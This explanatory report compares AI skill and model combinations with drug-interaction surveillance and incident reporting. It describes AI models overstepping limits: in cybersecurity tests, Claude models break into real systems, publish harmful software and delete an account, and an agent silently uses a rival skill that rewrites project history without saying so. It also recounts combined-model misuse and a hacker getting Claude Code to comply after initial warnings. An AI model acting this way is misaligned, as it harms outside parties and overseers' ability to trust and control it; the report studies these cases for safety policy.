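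The evidence for authorization confusion is weaker, because much of the effect came from the context and not from the combination of skills. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% when the agent received a description of a related task, with no second skill involved. Strong advice from another skill raised the rate by only seven more percentage points. In a smaller set of 52 cases, plain findings from another skill led to risky approvals 18.4% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the task description alone.

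SCR-Bench also gives little idea of how often such harm occurs in practice. It uses skills and tasks chosen to fit each other, which makes **a** much higher than it would be for an average user. Someone who installs the same two skills may never have a task that uses both.

### Interference without an attacker

Tools and skills can also interfere with each other when nobody intends harm and no combination is forbidden. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines tool-space interference as a loss of effectiveness when reasonable tools or agents are present together. Its main example is a team of agents that can use GitHub, a site for sharing code, through a browser, typed commands or a dedicated tool. Each route works, but if one agent switches to another version of the project in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the next agent may edit the wrong version.

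In the summer of 2025, Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 tool servers, which are packages of tools for other people's agents. They found several likely sources of interference:

- **Shared names.** The researchers found name collisions among 775 tools. Tools called "search" appeared on 32 servers. Some software reports an error when two tools have the same name, and other software adds a prefix to tell them apart.
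- **Too many tools.** OpenAI advised developers to offer a model fewer than 20 tools at a time and allowed no more than 128. Most servers had four or fewer, but one had 256.
- **Long replies.** Half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer, a token being a short piece of text. One averaged 557,766, more than many models of the time could hold, which would leave no room for results from other tools.
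- **Hidden errors.** Of 5,983 replies that carried no error mark, a language model judged that 3,536 were in fact errors.

The researchers inspected each server separately, so the survey shows that the conditions for interference are common but does not measure the interference itself. The limits on tools and text date from 2025, and newer models may handle more of both.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured interference directly in *One Skill Too Many*, using a design that resembles a drug interaction trial. For 312 pairs of skills that do the same job, they gave three Claude models the same task with the first skill alone, the second alone, both together, and the first with an unrelated skill. The last condition separates the effect of adding a competing skill from the effect of adding any skill.

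| Installed | Runs that used the first skill |
|---|---|
| First skill alone | 70% |
| First skill and an unrelated one | 64% |
| First skill and a rival | 50% |

The agents completed the task about equally often with and without the rival, so a test that checked only for completion would have found no problem. But when the rival replaced the first skill, the agents lost whatever the first skill did differently. In one case, a project's skill for saving progress notes forbade any change to the project's recorded history. When a rival skill was present, the agent used it instead, changed the history, and did not mention which skill it had used. Of the 113 runs in which a rival replaced the first skill, only one ended with a reply that named the skill used.

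The average loss was modest, with agents meeting 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the first skill contained. A smaller test with OpenAI's coding agent found a similar drop in the use of the first skill. But Yan and colleagues also examined the skills in public code projects and estimate that 23.5% of installed skills are already installed alongside a rival. SkillReact lacks such information about co-exposure, the use of two components together.

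Two skills that do the same job often need the same capabilities, so combining them may add no new capabilities and give SkillReact no basis for flagging the pair.

### Capabilities compared with enzymes

SkillReact uses capabilities the way drug screening uses enzymes. In both, a few facts about each component predict risks in pairs that nobody has yet used together. SkillReact can also check a new skill at once against everything already in the registry.

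People invent the list of capabilities and decide where one ends and the next begins, whereas enzymes exist whether or not anyone lists them, and any competent laboratory can measure how strongly a drug blocks one. "Outgoing network access" covers connections to both a weather service and an unknown address, though the second is far more worrying. The number of flagged pairs also depends on which combinations are forbidden. If file reading with network access had not been on that list, SkillReact would have flagged 12.5% of the pairs instead of 22.25%.

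Another sensible list would flag different pairs. For example, Invariant Labs (2025), part of the security company Snyk, released an early scanner that checks the whole set of tools on a user's computer. It checks whether each tool handles sensitive data, can send it out, or brings in text from untrusted sources, where an attacker could hide instructions. SkillReact has no label for untrusted text.

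The facts about each component are also less reliable. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list lets those tools run without confirmation prompts and doesn't stop the skill from using others. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose opening section they could read, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. A registry therefore has to work out each skill's capabilities itself, using keyword searches, language models or test runs, all of which produce errors.

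SkillReact also gives only a yes-or-no result for each pair. Enzyme tests help predict how much drug exposure will change, so regulators can ignore a 5% rise and forbid a tenfold one. SkillReact grades each combination as medium, high or critical in advance, so two pairs that complete the same combination get the same grade, however different the skills are.

The most serious difference from drug testing is probably how much the results depend on context. One index drug can represent many others because an enzyme works in much the same way in most people, but no single AI model can do this for the rest. In the trust transfer test, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill in every trial after an approving review, while its successor, Opus 4.6, did so in 25%. A registry that had tested its skills with Opus 4.5 would have had to test them again with Opus 4.6. Results also depend on the request,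 as the difference between Wang's two tests of Sonnet shows.

A capability list is therefore best used to choose which pairs to examine. Evidence that a pair is dangerous has to come from experiments like those of Xie and Yan, run on the models people use, with each skill also tested alone for comparison.

### Checks at installation

Wang's team proposes running SkillReact whenever a user installs a skill. The program adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already installed and checks for new forbidden combinations. It blocks the installation if any of them is critical and warns the user if they are less severe. It can also show which earlier skill supplies the capability that completes the combination. The check takes less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills.

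This design limits the number of warnings, since each of the ten combinations can trigger only one as the collection grows. But after one skill completes a combination, the program gives no warning when another skill completes the same combination, even if the later skill is much riskier. More than half of the skills complete a combination alone, so many users would reach that point with their first or second skill.

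Listing every flagged pair would keep risky pairs from going unreported but produce many false alarms. Ten skills that each pass alone form 45 pairs. At the rates Wang's team found, about ten of those pairs would be flagged and two would be real risks. Automatic blocking would also act on many false alarms. Leaking credentials counts as critical, but the reviewer judged only five of 20 such matches to be real.

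Users may soon stop reading warnings about risky pairs, as doctors do with prescribing alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

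The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests. That check stopped 89% of the same commands. It judges each action just before the agent takes it, when the command and its destination are known, whereas an installation check has to judge what two skills might do in some future task.

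Yan and colleagues had similar success by intervening during the task. When an agent first opened the rival skill, their program directed it to the one the user had chosen. The agent switched in 96% of 179 cases, and its task completion rate did not fall. This works only if the program can identify which skill the user prefers.

For leaks, Wang's team suggests asking the user only when information from a file-reading skill is about to pass to an unrelated skill with network access. The user would see a question about a particular transfer instead of a warning about every suspicious pair. The agent's software would have to track where each piece of information came from, even after the model had summarised or reworded it.

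## Misuse that combines separately tested AI models

People may install two risky agent skills without knowing it, but they can also combine AI models on purpose to get harmful help that neither model would provide alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this with models of that year and found that, on some harmful tasks, two models together succeeded more than ten times as often as either did alone.

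### Two models compared with one

Each pair in the main experiments combined a capable model, which usually refused harmful requests, with a weaker one, which usually complied but did poor work. The capable models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weaker ones, including Meta's Llama 2 and two models from the French company Mistral, were free to download. The researchers did not have to trick the capable model into breaking its rules.

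They also gave each text model the whole job by itself, once as a single request and once in parts. Splitting the job shows whether a pair succeeded because it had two models or only because someone had split up the work. The table gives the better of the two results for each model alone.

| Harmful task | Weaker model | Capable model | Weaker alone | Capable alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
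| Program with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Program with a deliberate security flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit image in an unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

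Under the additive baseline that Ω uses for drugs, the first pair's expected success rate was about 3%. Its actual rate was 43%, which indicates a very strong interaction. In the third pair, Mixtral completed a quarter of the tasks alone, and with 300 tasks in the test, chance could explain the rise to 31%.

The word "safe" in the paper's title also fits Mixtral and Mistral 7B poorly. A model that writes a quarter of the flawed programs by itself would fail a reasonable misuse test, so its pairings are not hazardous combinations in the strict sense. The word fits Llama 2 70B better, but that model passed only because it did the work badly, and it would also have failed a test that counted refusals.

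One language model wrote the programming tasks and another, GPT-4, graded the answers, because hiring security experts would have cost too much. The researchers graded the images themselves, without knowing which model had made each one. They did not try every known jailbreak on the capable models, and on some tasks a jailbreak might have worked better than using a second model.

The rates are for models that are now long out of date. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both kinds of model improved, but their evidence is uneven. Llama 2 70B worked far better in combination than the two smaller versions, yet the middle version did worse than the smallest. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model, lowered the success rate with Llama 2 70B only from 42.7% to 39.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

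Jones and colleagues presented the study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Since then, investigations of real misuse have confirmed that people use several companies' models in one operation. The investigations did not compare the results with what a single model could have done, so they cannot show how much the additional models helped.

### Why a deliberate combination is hard to see

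The woman who took terfenadine with ketoconazole did not intend the interaction, and when she went to hospital her doctors could find out what she had taken and publish the case. A person who combines AI models to do harm wants the combined effect and has good reason to hide it. The victim of a scam or a break-in rarely knows which models the attacker used, so a report of the harm would probably not name them. Without those names, investigators could not use a measure such as Ω to search the reports for pairs of models that keep appearing together, as is done with drug reports.

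A misuser can also adapt. Ketoconazole blocks the same enzyme whatever regulators do, but a person whose request one model refuses can try another.

The companies that run the models have better records than the victims, but each company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an abuse. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests. Most of the hacking-related activity the company found involved ordinary-looking requests, and people probably used the results for harm elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's behavior over time. But even a long history may look harmless if the requests that would reveal the user's purpose went to another company's model.

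### How prescription monitoring joins the records

Some people also combine drugs deliberately, seeking out opioid painkillers together with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, because each strengthens the other's effect. Both drugs slow breathing, and together they can stop it. A patient who wants both can get each from a different doctor, and each prescription may look reasonable to the doctor who writes it.

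Prescription monitoring programmes address this by putting records of different doctors' prescriptions in one place. When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it sends a record to a database that the state oversees. Before prescribing, a doctor can look the patient up and see which controlled drugs they have already received. Between 2014 and 2019, 40 US states began to require this check before at least some opioid prescriptions, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*. Gunadi and Shi (2023) explain in *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* that some of these rules cover only opioids or benzodiazepines, while others extend to more drugs. Some programmes also share data across state borders or send alerts to doctors who have not requested them.

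*Opioid deprescribing*, a review, concludes that the programmes can reduce harm from opioids and that they work better when doctors have to use them. *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors* followed 11 states from 2010 to 2016 and counted episodes in which one patient obtained drugs from several providers. At the start, the states' rates ranged from 4.3 to 24 episodes per 100,000 residents, and the rate fell substantially in every state with data. Doctors were also becoming more careful with opioids in those years, so the programmes may explain only part of the fall.

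In the Australian state of Tasmania, deaths linked to prescribed opioids fell by a third after real-time monitoring began, to an average of 17 a year between 2010 and 2014 (*A comparison of opioids and benzodiazepines dispensing in Australia*). The drop was eight or nine deaths a year in one small state, and there was no comparison group.

Even so, the combination of opioids and benzodiazepines remained common. In each month of 2017, about a fifth of US patients with an opioid prescription also had a benzodiazepine prescription that overlapped it by at least one day, and benzodiazepines were involved in 32.5% of opioid overdose deaths in the first half of 2018. Both figures come from *Association Between Receipt of Overlapping Opioid and Benzodiazepine Prescriptions From Multiple Prescribers*. Some of those who died had probably bought their drugs illegally, in sales that no database could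 record.

*Exposure-Response Association Between Concurrent Opioid and Benzodiazepine Use* studied older and disabled Americans on Medicare and found that the risk of overdose was highest in the first days of taking both drugs. The paper criticises a quality measure that counts only patients with 15 or more days of overlap, because the most dangerous period has passed by then. A check before the first joint dose can prevent harm that a later review would find only after it had happened.

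The same review that found benefits also cites research linking the programmes to more heroin overdoses, presumably because some people who could no longer get prescriptions turned to street drugs. It also reports that checks can damage patients' trust in their doctors and leave pain undertreated.

The method also unavoidably reduces patients' privacy. Nobody can tell in advance which two harmless-looking prescriptions will be dangerous together, so the database has to hold everyone's prescriptions, even though most of these people have misused nothing. A record of a stimulant or a benzodiazepine can reveal that a patient has been treated for attention deficit disorder or anxiety, and the patient cannot keep this from the next doctor who checks the database.

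So drug surveillance can deal with people who choose a dangerous combination and conceal it, but it does so with records of exposure collected before any harm, rather than reports of harm. It also depends on conditions that AI lacks. Pharmacies are licensed, they usually know their customers' identities, and the law requires them to record a short list of drugs. An AI user can open an account under a false name. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer leaves no record with any company, much as a heroin buyer leaves none with a pharmacy.

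### Real cases and how they came to light

AI companies have published many reports of misuse since 2024, and several describe actors who used more than one company's models. OpenAI called this a growing trend in October 2025. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and asked it how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that they did so.

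The phishing case shows how outside records can supply missing evidence. Security companies had already published reports on what appeared to be the same group. Someone had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

In another case, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. Anthropic later published a description of an operation it had stopped on Claude in 2025, which helped OpenAI link both operations to the same actor. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. However, the actor may have used them at different times, and OpenAI made the link only after both companies had separately found activity to ban.

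Other cases came to light because the people responsible were careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user pasted in described the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI would probably not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had edited the report by hand. The campaign seems to have achieved little, as its YouTube videos had views in single digits.

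AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a similarly lucky discovery by Amazon's security team. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, devices that guard a network's connection to the internet, in over 55 countries. The team came across a server where the attacker had left tools, plans, stolen settings and program code for anyone to read. These files showed that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one for most of the planning and programming and another for help with moving further into a network after breaking in.

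Outside researchers also uncovered the theft of millions of citizens' records from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (Live Science, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, 2026). The security company Gambit found long, publicly accessible conversations with Claude about the attack while testing new ways to watch hackers online (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved (Schneier on Security, *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*).

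The Mexican case is a poor example of harm from combining two models that are harmless separately, because Claude's safeguards failed regardless of what the other model contributed. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, running thousands of commands on government networks. The firewall case is also ambiguous, since the attacker might have done nearly as well with the first service alone. In drug surveillance terms, these cases establish co-exposure but not an interaction.

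These cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators learned of the second model from a rival's report, a careless request or an unprotected server, so an actor who made no such mistake would be missing from the record. OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but it does not say how many used other companies' models and could not know the full number.

Stolen API keys make this misuse even harder to detect. Providers use these codes to charge a program's use of a model to a customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media. The activist's software ran on stolen keys and compared findings from different AI models. Another group stole keys for several providers from a single AI vendor. Requests made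 with a stolen key look like the customer's own, so even a database that joined every company's records would attribute the two halves of a combined misuse to victims of theft, quite possibly two different ones.

### What companies share with each other

AI has no counterpart to the prescription database. The nearest arrangement is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how it works. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they share three kinds of information:

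- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people who try to break into or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons or hacking

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum also built legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other. It distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which companies formally notify authorities after something has gone wrong. It warns that companies will share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report.

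After the first year of information-sharing, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security weaknesses and collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards, and that this had supported safety improvements. It gave no figures and mentioned no case in which members had found one person misusing two of their models.

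The agreement was not designed to find such people. A pharmacy reports every controlled prescription, suspicious or not, whereas an AI company shares what it has already recognised as a threat. If each half of an operation looks innocent, neither company has a reason to report it. An ordinary scam might also fall outside the three categories if its use of each model appears to be permitted. The makers of DeepSeek and Qwen are not members of the Forum, although it plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

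Companies could go further and routinely match their users' records, but this would intrude on privacy much more than matching prescriptions does. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, whereas a prescription record contains only drugs, doses and dates. Matching would also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose two companies have 100 million users in common, 1,000 of whom are planning serious harm. If matching caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so investigators would have to look into more than 100 innocent people for each misuser they found.

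Comparing only the accounts that one company has already banned would expose far fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share information from their investigations with industry partners where appropriate, so part of this already happens. Such comparisons could have revealed the A2Z link sooner, but they would not help with someone no company has yet caught.

### Defences outside the model

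If neither the model nor the company that runs it has information about the whole operation, the defence may have to be elsewhere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, using phishing as their main example. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which isn't shown to the model that wrote the email. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the effort into the places where attackers use a model's output, with defences such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

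The firewall case supports them. The attacker got in through weak passwords and control pages that owners had left open to the internet, and gave up on better-protected networks. A second check at login would have blocked much of the campaign, no matter how many AI services the attacker used.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever the user intends. They also think companies that host models should monitor for misuse and report it, because judging an account after hundreds of requests is easier than judging a single request. They concede that outside defences shift much of the burden from AI developers to the rest of society.

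A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to a general rule. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so the choice should be made case by case. The results of Jones's team also give this reply some support, because refusals made misuse harder, though they didn't prevent it. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly every harmful request, which forced the misuser to rely on a weaker model for part of the work, and even the best pair of models failed about half the time. Opus without its safeguards would probably have done better.

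### Testing pairs before release

Jones and colleagues conclude instead that developers should test a new model together with others before releasing it. They also recommend repeating the tests while the model remains in use, because each model that anyone releases later creates new pairs. Testing every pair fully would be expensive.

Drug companies solve the equivalent problem with index drugs. A developer could likewise choose several capable, freely available models that seldom refuse and let them stand for the rest. The 2024 results suggest that one would not be enough. When combined with Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B worked better than Mixtral for producing flawed programs (49.7% against 31.3%), but Mixtral worked much better for hacking scripts (21.5% against 5.4%). The developer would also have to replace the chosen models as stronger ones appeared.

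Developers also have little reason to test thoroughly for this kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company benefits from discovering that its model gives dangerous answers, because it can train the model to stop. But if it discovers that its model is useful for the harmless half of an attack, it can't fix that without making the model refuse ordinary work, and releasing the model anyway would mean knowingly helping attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to look for these uses, so that defenders get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

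Such a test would be most useful if it measured how much the new model improves on the pairs people can already use. If the best existing pair completes 40% of a set of attacks and the new model raises this to 42%, delaying its release would achieve little. If the new model raises the figure from 5% to 40%, the developer has good reason to delay the release until likely targets have had time to prepare.

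## The 2026 AI test incidents and what incident reports record

Testing a model before release can create a dangerous combination. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test environment connected. Anthropic found all four incidents by searching its own records, not through complaints from victims. Those records contain far more detail than AI incident reports usually do.

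### What combined in the tests

In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret text on a machine belonging to a fictional company. One outside firm, Irregular, supplied all four exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents, and a fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September adds the fourth. Every incident involved the same five elements:

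- a model capable of breaking into computers
- no cybersecurity safeguards, because the testers wanted to measure what the model could do without them
- an instruction to break in, with no limit on where the model could look
- a statement that the model had no internet access
- a working internet connection

Something else also went wrong each time:

| Model | Runs | What else went wrong | Effect outside the test |
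|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | The model copied the real company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise referred to a real public software library | The model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
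| An unreleased research model | 1 | The target machine shut down after 24 hours, before the model had finished | The model entered unrelated systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up failed | The model entered an outside system and read one person's private information |

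Telling a model that it has no internet access does no harm if that is true, and many agents work safely with an open connection. Together, the statement and the open connection gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. But this was not strictly a hazardous combination, because the connection was a fault that testers could have found by checking the test environment alone.

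The false statement may not have been necessary. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and on July 27 it notified the affected organisations. The two it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

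The first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator that was preparing its own investigation. The missing set contained the fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

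OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its old records, and a gap in that search led to a much larger search. Anthropic could go back to the complete record of every run, whereas a drug regulator depends on doctors to remember and report past cases.

### Replaying the incidents

Complete records also let Anthropic experiment on the incidents. It cut a record off just before a harmful step, changed one detail and let the same model continue. This helps show which detail mattered, much as stopping and restarting a drug helps show whether it caused a reaction.

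| Model | What Anthropic changed | Replays in which the model held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction from the tester forbidding access | 100% |
| Research model | Nothing | 5.5% |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictional | 0% |
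| Research model | Inserted a thought that the company was real | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the step | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 40% |

The definition of holding back differs between models, so the figures are comparable only within each model. Opus 4.7 already regarded the company as real, and more evidence of this changed little. Its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission, while the research model's behavior depended on whether it believed the company was real. The same faulty environment therefore led to harm in different ways, and a fix based on one model's incident might not work for another.

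Mythos 5 responded least to evidence that a system was real. Such evidence made it much more likely to mention that possibility, but it carried on about as often as without it. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

In another replay, the research model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the real incident. The lack of a working way to end the task therefore probably contributed to two of the four incidents.

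These experiments are limited because a replay begins partway through a run, so the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. Longer replays also need another Claude model to imitate the outside systems' responses. Repeating each exercise from the start with a true statement about internet access would be a better test of the central combination. In July, Anthropic said only that such a statement might have changed the models' behaviour.

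The replays also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' output repeatedly described everything as simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

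A report filed in July would have given a cause that the company substantially revised six weeks later, but its list of what had been connected to what would not have needed such revision.

### The data a search for combinations needs

A drug report is supposed to list the patient's other medicines as well as the suspected one. To search AI reports for dangerous combinations in the same way, analysts would need each report to include:

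- every model involved, with its exact version
- every tool and skill available to the agent, with its version
- the permissions and connections the agent actually had
- the safeguards that were switched on
- the agent's instructions, including any limits and any way to stop
- what happened, and when

The third item has to come from the running system, because a report based on the test plan would have recorded that the models had no internet access and left out the most important fact.

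Analysts would also need to know how many sessions used each combination without harm. Drug report databases have no equivalent count, but AI companies could count these sessions automatically and share only the totals, without revealing anyone's conversations.

### What the existing channels record

None of the main reporting channels requires all of this information:

| Channel | Who reports | Model named | Versions, tools and permissions | Harmless uses counted |
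|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | The public and news media | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | The system's provider | The system, in the draft form | Not as a full list | No |
| EU duty for the most powerful general models | The model's developer | Yes | Only as part of the explanation | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | Not required | Not required | No |
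| Aggregated individual reporting (proposed) | People affected by one system | Yes | Optional | Possible if the developer runs it |

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and an OECD monitor collects news headlines about AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that most entries in such databases are news events. One entry, for example, describes how New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software, but not a particular error the software made. Analysts can count such events by type and severity, but they can't learn much from them about how a system behaves. News stories also seldom list the tools and permissions involved.

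Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission drafted a form for these reports in 2025, which covers the system's identity, the timeline, the severity of the outcome and the steps taken in response, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

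An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its starting date may not have changed. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty in Article 73 probably applies to little for now.

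The second duty, in Article 55, already applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

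The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert says the form's fields follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for the model involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. A thorough developer would probably mention the relevant tools and permissions in that analysis. But without a standard list of components, a developer might leave out one that looked harmless, and analysts could not reliably search many reports for the same combination.

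OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in that case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. That it had to ask how many suggests that the Commission did not yet have a full count of the harmful cases, let alone the harmless ones.

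**California.** The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended adverse event reporting in 2025, set out general principles and did not settle which components a report should name or who should count harmless uses. Later that year the state passed SB 53, which created a reporting system for "critical safety incidents". The legal database CounselStack reproduces the four items that a report must contain:

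- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model

A report can therefore meet these requirements without naming the model. The law's reporting requirement is borrowed from medicine, but it doesn't include a list of the AI systems involved, which would be the equivalent of a list of the drugs a patient was taking.

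California's reporting system is in operation. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. According to AI CERTs, developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Confidentiality may encourage reporting, but it prevents outside researchers from searching the reports for patterns.

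The law also won't cover many incidents, because it applies only to events involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. It may not have covered Anthropic's four incidents, since there is no sign that anyone was physically hurt.

**Aggregated individual reporting**, a proposal Dai and colleagues first published in 2025, comes closest to drug surveillance. People who use an AI system or are affected by it would report bad experiences. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns and act on them. For example, a hospital might learn from its staff that an AI note-taker makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

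One of their models is VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people after a COVID-19 vaccine, and later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. A similar analysis of AI incident reports might show that a harm occurs mostly when a particular tool is present, but only if the reports name the tool.

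Each reporting system in the proposal covers one AI system, and the reporting system's designers decide what the form includes. If the form covers only a chatbot, a harm that occurs only when the chatbot is used with one add-on may look like an occasional fault of the chatbot. The administrator could set up a separate reporting system for the chatbot with that add-on, but would first have to suspect the combination.

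Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that reports cannot show how common a problem is without data on how much the product is used. A developer that collects reports about its own product has that data, but it may ignore or hide unwelcome findings. An outside group is more independent but would usually know only what the reports contain.

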